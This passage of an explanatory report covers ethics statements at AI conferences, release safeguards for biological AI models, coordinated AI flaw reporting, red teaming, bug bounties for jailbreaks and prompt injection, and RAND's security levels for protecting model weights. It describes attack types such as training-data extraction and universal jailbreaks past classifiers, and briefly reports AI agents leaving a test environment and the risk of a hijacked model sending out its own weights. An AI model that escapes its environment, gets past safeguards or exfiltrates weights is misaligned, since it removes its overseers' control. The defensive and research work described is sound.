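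Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations were missing or no longer than ten words. A short explanation can be enough, as Jinnath and Zhao accept, and someone who used an AI assistant only to correct grammar doesn't need a paragraph to explain it. Leaving the explanation blank is harder to defend, and authors did so in 17% of cases when they had not discussed risks, but in only 3% when they had not given details of their use of AI assistants.

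Even a "yes" may mean little, because some authors supported it by citing a limitations section that covered only technical problems. According to Jinnath and Zhao, an earlier study of 10,405 submissions found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Authors who know this have an incentive to answer "yes", even if the correlation exists only because better papers report more.

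Music researchers have tried both compulsory and optional statements. In 2024, ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offered authors an extra page for ethics that didn't count towards the length limit. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of those statements mentioned only IRB approval and two others had no real discussion, so 29 papers (22%) discussed ethical implications, a low figure that a lack of space can't explain.

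NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires papers to include an ethics statement. In 2024 and 2025, 49 of its 50 AI-related papers included one, but most of the statements covered matters such as funding, consent and conflicts of interest, as the conference had instructed.

| Conference | Rule on statements | Papers examined | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
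| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory, but authors could write "not applicable" | 1,898 | 90%, not counting opt-outs |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 2,334 | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 133 | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | Compulsory | 50 related to AI | 98% |

Across these conferences, which cover different fields, nearly all authors write an ethics statement when one is required, compared with about a third or fewer when it isn't. What they write depends heavily on what the conference asks for. Compulsory statements with specific questions about harm would probably work better than open-ended statements or long checklists, though they would still produce some empty answers.

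Authors may also have legal reasons to leave some risks out. A company that trains models on commercial recordings, for example, has an obvious reason not to discuss copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only 13 of the 25 had an ethics statement. Only two of those statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR, though these numbers are small.

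### University centres and teaching

Some bad ethics statements may come from inexperience. In the Stanford interviews, 92% of researchers had never been through another structured ethics review, and several asked for examples or training. One medical researcher wanted help judging how serious a particular concern was, but the review had not provided it.

Universities do offer some training. *Welcome 2025-2026 Graduate Student Fellows*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, announces a programme of seminars and workshops that help graduate students connect their research to moral and social questions. The centre also has a fellowship for mid-career people who work with technology. The fellowship doubled in size in its second year, to 13 fellows from technology companies, civil society and government, according to the centre's *Welcoming our 2026 Ethics and Technology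 Practitioner Fellows*.

The announcements are evidence that the programmes exist and that one is growing, but not that they change anyone's research. Students who apply for an ethics fellowship probably care about ethics already, so a more informative test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, using their later papers to see which group more often changed a design or held back a risky model.

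The same problem arises with research centres and compulsory courses. An institute such as Mila can publish many safety papers, but some of its researchers would have studied safety anywhere. Attendance at a compulsory course depends less on who chooses to enrol, but students can pass the exam and still release whatever they like.

### Biological models as a test of release practice

Biological AI models can design proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus. They could speed up drug and vaccine development, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Universities make most of the publicly documented ones, so these models are a good test of what academics do when a risk is well known and they decide whether to release the model.

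*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% had documented safeguards. The figure was 95% for frontier language models, which Epoch AI included because they can help with biology, but only 1.4% for the others, or about 17 models. Checks for dangers before release were also rare. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had tests for risky capabilities.

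Epoch AI attributes the "vast majority" of the models to universities but gives no percentage, and it has information on institutions for only about 72% of models. It also does not report what share of university models have safeguards, but that share must be low. Even if universities had made only 60% of the models other than frontier language models, but had made all 17 of the ones with safeguards, only 2.4% of university models would have safeguards.

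Many of the models may be of little use to an attacker, so a low rate doesn't mean that nearly all these researchers were careless. The count may also miss some safeguards. Developers may not have described all of theirs, and Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the language model reported, but they fully reviewed only 72 models by hand.

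The policy research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red, for high concern, and 15 were rated amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that over 60% of the tools in the highest category were open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

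The published figures don't show how many of those eight came from universities. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which covers a later RAND report, names academia and research institutes among the sources of open tools that cause concern. Drug and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data private.

Some existing safeguards are also weak. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing sequences and may restore the abilities the developers tried to withhold. Epoch AI did not assess whether safeguards worked, so its 3.2% figure measures only the share of developers that tried to add them.

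### The case for open publication

Publishing a model lets other researchers check its results, adapt it to a new problem, and keep using it after the original team has moved on. In Epoch AI's collection, 253 models (about one in five) are adaptations of an earlier one, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Much of that work would have been harder if ESM-2's developers had kept its weights private. Zakaria's team found tools from 76 countries, and laboratories with little money probably gain the most from free ones.

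Researchers can also argue that their model adds little to the danger. One team in the Stanford review planned to build models that analyse satellite images for environmental research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance, but pointed out that such states could already collect the data to train their own. The panel replied that the team was assuming these states would prefer other data and models to the team's. The same disagreement applies to biology, where a new model's importance depends on what a would-be attacker could already do without it.

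The main reply to the case for openness is that nobody can undo a release. A company that finds people misusing a model on its own servers can add restrictions or switch the model off, but a university can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting too long can also do harm, for example by delaying a vaccine, but researchers can still publish a model later if it turns out to be safe.

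This is a strong reason for caution with the most dangerous models but a poor reason to restrict biological AI in general. Only 13 of the 57 leading tools got a red rating, and the share among ordinary tools is probably lower. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's later report, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

Developers can choose options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes different levels of access according to a tool's risk in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with checks on who is using the riskier ones. It suggests that developers let people use a tool over the internet without downloading it, which could even widen access, since users wouldn't need their own hardware. Few developers rely on this approach so far, and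 only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's collection are available solely this way.

Managed access would be hard for many university teams. A professor with two doctoral students can put files online in an afternoon, but would struggle to run a server for years or check the credentials of everyone who requests access. Some users would also no longer be able to adapt the model. Funders or national institutes would probably have to host the riskiest tools and pay for the checks.

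Someone would also have to decide which tools are risky before their developers release them. RAND is planning an online calculator that would let developers rate their own models and find suitable safeguards, but it would be voluntary, and researchers eager to publish may not use it. A funder could instead make the rating a condition of a grant, as Stanford does with its ethics statements, and ask for a release plan before the model is finished.

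## Flaw reporting and red teaming: what AI has taken from computer security

Developers miss some flaws before they release a model, and outsiders who find them later need somewhere to report them. Computer-security specialists have spent about three decades developing a process for this. AI companies have borrowed red teaming from them and copied parts of the reporting process. Some of what they left out would be hard to apply to AI models, but they could adopt much of the rest.

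### How ordinary software gets repaired

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually has five steps. Suppose a researcher discovers that a program for managing hospital records lets any user read every patient's file. She reports this privately to the company that makes the program, with the version number and instructions for reproducing the problem. The company triages the report, which means checking that the problem is real, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it. Its engineers then write a fix, often a small change to the code, and customers install it. Finally, the company or the researcher publishes the details so customers who haven't updated know they should.

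Researchers report a flaw to the company before publishing it because publishing first would tell attackers about an unrepaired weakness. But a company could leave a privately reported flaw unfixed indefinitely, so it normally lets the researcher publish after a grace period.

A coordinator can help when several companies' products share a weakness. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), run by the university's Software Engineering Institute, does this. Its specialists review a reported weakness and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the weakness a standard identification number and publish a note about it, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem.

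Flaw disclosure is a well-established norm in computer security, and in some places it is law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies and that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process. It also cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' repairs.

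### One AI flaw, several companies

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI flaw that affected more than one company. Researchers found a way to make a language model reveal some of its training data, which can include personal information. They told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so whoever finds it would ideally test it on several models before reporting it. But this is nobody's job, and each company has its own rules on what outsiders may test.

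Private reporting is the next weak point, because companies don't normally pass reports on and the finder has to contact each one separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The finder may also have no reason to contact a company that hasn't yet released the affected model.

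Each company applies its own rules when triaging flaw reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Four policies accepted reports of data leaking from models and two excluded them, so one company might reject a report that another treats as urgent.

Fixes are also harder to share for AI models than for ordinary software. When many programs use the same piece of code, one corrected version can serve them all, but OpenAI's fix protected only OpenAI's models, and Google would have needed its own.

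Publication should at least have warned other developers. Sinha and colleagues say better coordination might have prevented the problem at Google, but they don't establish what went wrong. Google's staff may not have known about the flaw, or they may have known and failed to fix it. A coordinator would have helped much more in the first case than in the second.

### What 12 reporting systems ask for

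Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate across organisations. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five design problems in current systems and built their own system, FLARE-AI, to address them.

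Many researchers don't know that systems for reporting AI flaws exist. Several of those consulted had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting channels, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous and what would happen to their reports.

Some of the systems accept only security vulnerabilities, while others accept only incidents that have already happened. Google's form defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme covers only three. The systems also categorise flaws and harms differently, which makes it hard to transfer a report from one to another.

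A third problem is that reporting systems often collect too little information. The form from MITRE, an American non-profit that helps maintain the standard list of software vulnerabilities, has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's has seven. Most systems collect only a model's name or leave the details to an open-ended answer. A developer also needs to know the version and whether the reporter used the model through the company's website, its programming interface or another company's product.

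Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, although the eight systems that coordinate across organisations include channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only two of the 12 forms have a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

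The last problem is material that is illegal to possess, whatever the reason. A researcher who saves an image as evidence that a model can generate child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime, and so may anyone who receives the report. The comparison lists only the AI Incident Database as offering guidance on this, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

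Security researchers wanted a new reporting system to use short forms, and warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off. Developers and coordinators wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. A company can do little with a report that doesn't say which version was affected, but if the form is too long, the researcher may give up and send nothing. Academics added that people outside the company cannot answer some questions. For example, a user can rarely tell whether a model's training data or its hidden instructions caused a problem.

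FLARE-AI requires only six answers but lets reporters fill in up to 30 fields, and shows the extra questions only where relevant. Contact details are optional. Reporters can download the finished report, which is machine-readable, or choose which organisations should receive it. Recipients may still get only the six required answers, and the paper acknowledges that some will have to follow up.

CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped design the system, and several have promised to connect to it. This is good evidence that companies are willing to discuss a shared way of reporting flaws, but not yet that they have adopted one.

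There is much less evidence that FLARE-AI is being used. Security researchers reported real flaws while testing early versions, but the tests were meant to improve the form. When Zhu and colleagues announced the launch on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, and the paper leaves the effect on reporting rates to future research. According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, specialists expect the platform to have trouble filtering out irrelevant reports and to need support from bodies with enough authority to validate cases. A US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting flaws and maintain a central database, which could supply some of that authority.

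### Obstacles that come from the technology

The hospital program in the earlier example fails every time someone follows the researcher's instructions, but a language model can give a harmful answer once and then refuse the same request ten times. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

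This variation also makes repairs harder to check. If a flaw appears in 5% of attempts, a company that changes nothing and tests the model 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. It would need to run 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

Some companies only accept reports of flaws that can be reproduced at a minimum rate. OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers who report that hostile text can hijack an AI agent to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. The rule keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in five and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

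Many AI flaws also have no clean fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and Sinha and colleagues report that the field has made little progress in preventing this. Engineers can often fix ordinary software by correcting an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting, but a model may contain no such mistake, and retraining it may change its other behaviour.

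Computer security also has a few problems without a clean fix. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers patch the specific attacks they can, make others harder, and add layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with longer disclosure periods and more coordination. The lack of a clean fix is therefore a poor reason to go without a reporting process, though it makes it harder to decide when to publish. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, while keeping it secret leaves users unaware of the risk.

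A repair may not last into the next version of a model, and companies that run models on their own servers can change them without users noticing. A researcher who can no longer reproduce a flaw may not know whether the company fixed it or replaced the model, or whether the flaw just doesn't appear in every run. Downloaded copies of open models, however, keep the flaw even if the developer releases a fixed version.

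### Obstacles of law, incentives and custom

Companies could remove other obstacles, such as researchers' fear of legal action, without any technical advance. Testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service, and Sinha and colleagues found that leading providers' usage policies often don't protect people who do this in good faith.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But only 48 companies had policies that mentioned AI, and 96 had no reporting channel at all, so only about one company in five offered a safe harbour.

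In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

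However, it covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a travel agency builds a chatbot on another developer's model, it can authorise tests of its chatbot but can't waive the developer's right to sue. The travel agency's promise of support would help, but a researcher might reasonably want the developer's permission too.

Unclear scope also discourages reports. In the data Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025, 36% of companies had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Developers of AI models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, had fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy never mentioned them. A researcher couldn't have known from the policy that it would.

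The bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd added AI vulnerabilities to their submission forms, but 49 of the companies that use such platforms had not updated their own policies. Researchers could therefore select an AI category without knowing whether the company accepted such reports.

Companies have little incentive to pass reports on, because a warning may save a competitor from an embarrassing failure. Researchers can also have little incentive to report flaws privately, since filling in a dozen forms takes a day and may bring no reward, while a post on social media takes a few minutes and brings public credit. Zhu and colleagues say that many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead of reported privately, although they don't give a number.

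Companies are partly to blame for this. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time. A researcher who has been ignored may decide that publicity works better than a private report.

Researchers can publish some flaws before a company fixes them. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Security vulnerabilities are clearly defined problems that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix, including a few of the most severe jailbreaks. Transluce tells developers about these before it publishes. Most problems with how a model behaves count as behavioural flaws. If a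 chatbot gives unreliable advice, for example, a long embargo would protect the company's reputation more than its users.

Researchers also tried a more structured process at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, where hundreds of volunteers tested a language model after being told its purpose and which flaws counted. They had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The event applied ideas from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, in which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending software disclosure to flaws other than security ones. It shows that the process can work for AI when everyone agrees on the rules beforehand, which is easier at a conference than between competing companies.

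### Does AI red teaming need security's methods?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American military planners used red teams to play the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency began using them to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

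Sinha and colleagues argue that AI teams have adopted the term "red teaming" from computer security but left out many of its methods. They compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported preparing with a client before a test, as security teams do, or systematically scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses, and none of the security papers reported attacking an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what company teams do in private, but the lack of overlap on these practices suggests that the two groups have learned little from each other.

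A security team normally begins by agreeing on rules of engagement, which set out what it may attack, what it must avoid, and who will hear about the results. It also decides which attacker to imitate and what that attacker wants. AI teams often skip this second step, which can lead them to spend weeks on a jailbreak that yields information anyone could find with a web search. They may also concentrate on the model when a real attacker would go after a badly protected database connected to it. Sinha and colleagues add that AI teams lack mature tools, since much of the available software is unmaintained research code.

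Critics reply that AI is fundamentally different and that security's methods could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Some want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, partly because security teams mainly look for harm to an organisation, such as stolen data or lost money. A chatbot can seriously harm a user by encouraging their delusions, without an attacker or a security breach. Testing teams may need to include psychologists, and testers may themselves need protection from the effects of reading disturbing material for hours. If a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, the software itself becomes the adversary, and the closest parallel in security is a disloyal employee.

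Majumdar and colleagues also want AI teams to learn from security, but adopting all of its methods would not address their main criticism. They think red teaming should question a project from the beginning, including whether AI is needed at all, and they say security specialists had already narrowed it to an adversarial exercise. A team could therefore follow every security procedure and still be testing a product the company should not have built.

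AI teams have the strongest case for borrowing computer security methods that don't depend on how the software works. They can write rules of engagement, choose a realistic attacker and agree how to report results, even though nobody fully understands what happens inside the model. Techniques for finding specific coding mistakes will help with the software around a model but less with the model itself. Sinha and Grimes work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, which gives them some stake in the view that existing security bodies should take on AI. Their recommendations still leave plenty for AI specialists to do, including developing tests for rare failures and advising on risks to society.

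### What bug bounties pay for

A year after the first companies promised the White House that they would offer bug bounties or similar prizes, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies, pointed out that the promise was vague enough for even these programmes to satisfy it.

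Many companies have since changed their rules. Piao and colleagues counted seven that updated their AI disclosure policies in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. The flaws that those policies covered by August 2025 varied greatly:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a model's contents through queries | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
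| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that resembled ordinary security problems or threatened their own property. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense for security, because nobody else's data is exposed, but it is less convincing when the user wants the model's help to harm someone else. Google had a separate programme for reports of abuse. Meta excluded problems that researchers couldn't consistently reproduce.

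OpenAI now has a public safety bounty as well as its security bounty. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems and covers AI agents that browse the web or use a person's accounts. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. OpenAI had earlier argued that problems with models did not suit bounties because it couldn't fix them individually, and requiring a specific remedy preserves much of that reasoning.

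The largest rewards go to universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. OpenAI runs a private programme for those that defeat its biological safeguards and has raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's first programme was invitation-only and offered up to $15,000 in 2024, which Anthropic later raised to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The programme now also provides continuous checks on whether the safeguards still work, which is sensible because repairs may not last.

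These programmes are progress since 2024, when OpenAI's bounty excluded its models, but they still leave out many of the harms people experience. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41%, because journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim than a technical weakness that a company quietly repairs.

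Paying people for every false or offensive answer they report would be impractical, since anyone could produce thousands of them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through a dedicated reporting channel and share data with outside researchers. A company could then reward someone who demonstrated a pattern, such as worse medical advice for one group of patients.

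Bounties are also under strain in ordinary software. Apple has limited how many reports researchers can submit, after people flooded it with AI-generated descriptions of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the limit stopped an Italian start-up from reporting a real flaw that could have given attackers full control of a Mac. AI also finds many genuine flaws. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for handling them, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

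Duplicate reports could be a bigger problem for AI bounties than for computer security bounties, because anyone can turn one jailbreak into hundreds of slightly different reports by changing a few words. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. That would reduce the number of duplicates, but someone would still have to check whether two similar reports described the same flaw.

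## Protecting model weights: a security practice with little public evidence

Weight security is one of the hardest practices to check from outside. A company can protect its model weights without telling anyone, and may be safer keeping its measures secret, whereas a bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it. Yet a theft of the weights could undo much of a company's other safety work.

### What a thief gains

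Claude and ChatGPT run on servers that their developers or partners control, so the developers can filter requests and ban users. Anthropic did this when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone who stole the weights would escape this oversight and could also remove the model's safeguards.

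Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral.

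Weights are easier to protect than many other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most employees only need to use the model, not read its weights. A company can keep a few copies on closely guarded machines and give staff a software interface that returns the model's answers without letting anyone copy the weights. It can also isolate those machines from other networks, limit how much data leaves them, require several people to approve sensitive actions, and monitor software and employees for signs of theft.

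If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying all the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. One megabyte holds more than 150,000 words of text, so the limit would hardly affect a small research team, but it might affect a chatbot with millions of users. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought this measure was very useful and caused little disruption, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive.

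They agreed much more about confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. RAND's announcement of the study (2024) listed it among several priority measures that companies had not widely implemented but could introduce within a year. A year seems optimistic for confidential computing, which the study described as not yet ready for production.

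### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover. The experts estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method. An amateur, for example, might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in a company's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Each estimate is a rough judgement about one step in a theft and assumes the target has only ordinary commercial security.

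RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each is meant to stop:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
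| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

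Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND offers the measures as guidance, and adopting all of them doesn't guarantee that a company is secure. For example, if engineers forget about a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, strong security elsewhere won't protect that copy.

The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 required, but not about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Later work has built on RAND's levels, including *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for AI data centres.

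### What the low public scores measure

The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues scored companies on three indicators of weight security: whether a company described suitable cybersecurity for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, and Amazon and Google each scored one.

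The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place. The difference is the same as the effect of giving Palantir three points. The table of scores gives Palantir full marks, but the text lists it among the companies with zero.

As elsewhere in the study, a zero reflects a lack of published evidence, not necessarily poor security. Amazon, for example, got no point for insider threats because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models, but it may have a company-wide programme that covers them. Some other signatories mostly don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Meta, which also got zero, had released open models whose weights no longer needed protection, but it would still have needed to guard any weights it had not released.

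Wang and colleagues accept that describing every defence could weaken security. But each indicator had been met by at least one company, so they argue that the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk.

The Future of Life Institute decided it could not assess weight protection in its AI Safety Index because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. The index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, since a company can test carefully whether its model helps hackers and still guard the weights badly. The index also records whether companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but a signature alone is weak evidence that their weights are secure.

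### How secure are the leading companies?

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only company that Wang and colleagues credited with an insider risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft both said they had a secure research environment and controls on access. Google received credit for limiting access to weights.

Written policies on weight security have since become common. METR found that weight security was a shared element in the safety policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These policies describe the measures a company will take to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights. They are evidence that companies accept the need for protection, but only an inspection of the systems would show whether the measures are in place.

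The most specific public claim about current security comes from the Financial Times, which cited two anonymous people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse, but Reuters could not verify the report. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

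In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that this was likely to become less common. A company that kept weights on laptops would fall short of one of RAND's SL2 measures.

If the Financial Times is right, the two companies have probably improved their security since 2024, when RAND found that insider threat programmes and copy-resistant interfaces were not widely used. That would be evidence of adoption, but not necessarily of a safety norm. SL3 is meant to stop criminals, industrial spies and disloyal employees, all of whom threaten a company's profits, so a company that cared only about its intellectual property might pay for SL3 and go no further. Paying for SL4, which mainly adds protection against states, would be better evidence that a company took the risks to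 the public seriously.

SL3 should at least become easier to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) translates the level into 262 security controls that address 31 methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from an existing US government catalogue and designed them so that companies could introduce them within six to 12 months. An auditor could use this standard to test a company's claim to have reached SL3, but the report does not assess any company.

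### Cost, suppliers and outside testers

Each higher security level is much more burdensome than the last. At SL4, companies can no longer rely on software alone for critical protections and may have to change how their data centres are set up. At SL5, engineers trying to repair a serious fault might not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even if customers were waiting. A company that accepts such delays could lose business to a rival that doesn't.

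Tighter access can also slow research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would reduce the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run many experiments without direct access to the weights.

A company also depends on suppliers it doesn't control. RAND's description of SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and SL4 requires an audit of the source code in all hardware on the devices used. A developer that buys its chips and rents its data centres would need its suppliers to cooperate. Contractors are also a weak point. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access given to a contractor reportedly let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Using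 a model is different from stealing its weights, but a thief might start with the same kind of access.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, published after OpenAI's agents left a test environment in 2026, warns that an employee could hijack an AI model and make it send its own weights to a foreign government. Security teams therefore have to restrict both agents' and employees' access.

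Companies can usually let outsiders test a model without giving them the file that contains its weights. Most testers only need to question the model, sometimes without its safeguards. They can do this through the same kind of interface as the company's own researchers, one that makes the weights hard to copy.

People who test the security itself need to see more. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, lists a model's security among the things third parties may evaluate. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team and giving it access to the system's design and code. A dishonest or careless team member could become a risk, so the company has good reason to vet the team. But keeping all outsiders away would rule out the reviews RAND expects even at SL2.

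### Can companies prove their security without helping attackers?

A company that published a map of its network or a list of its alarms would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold these details from the public, but not from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.
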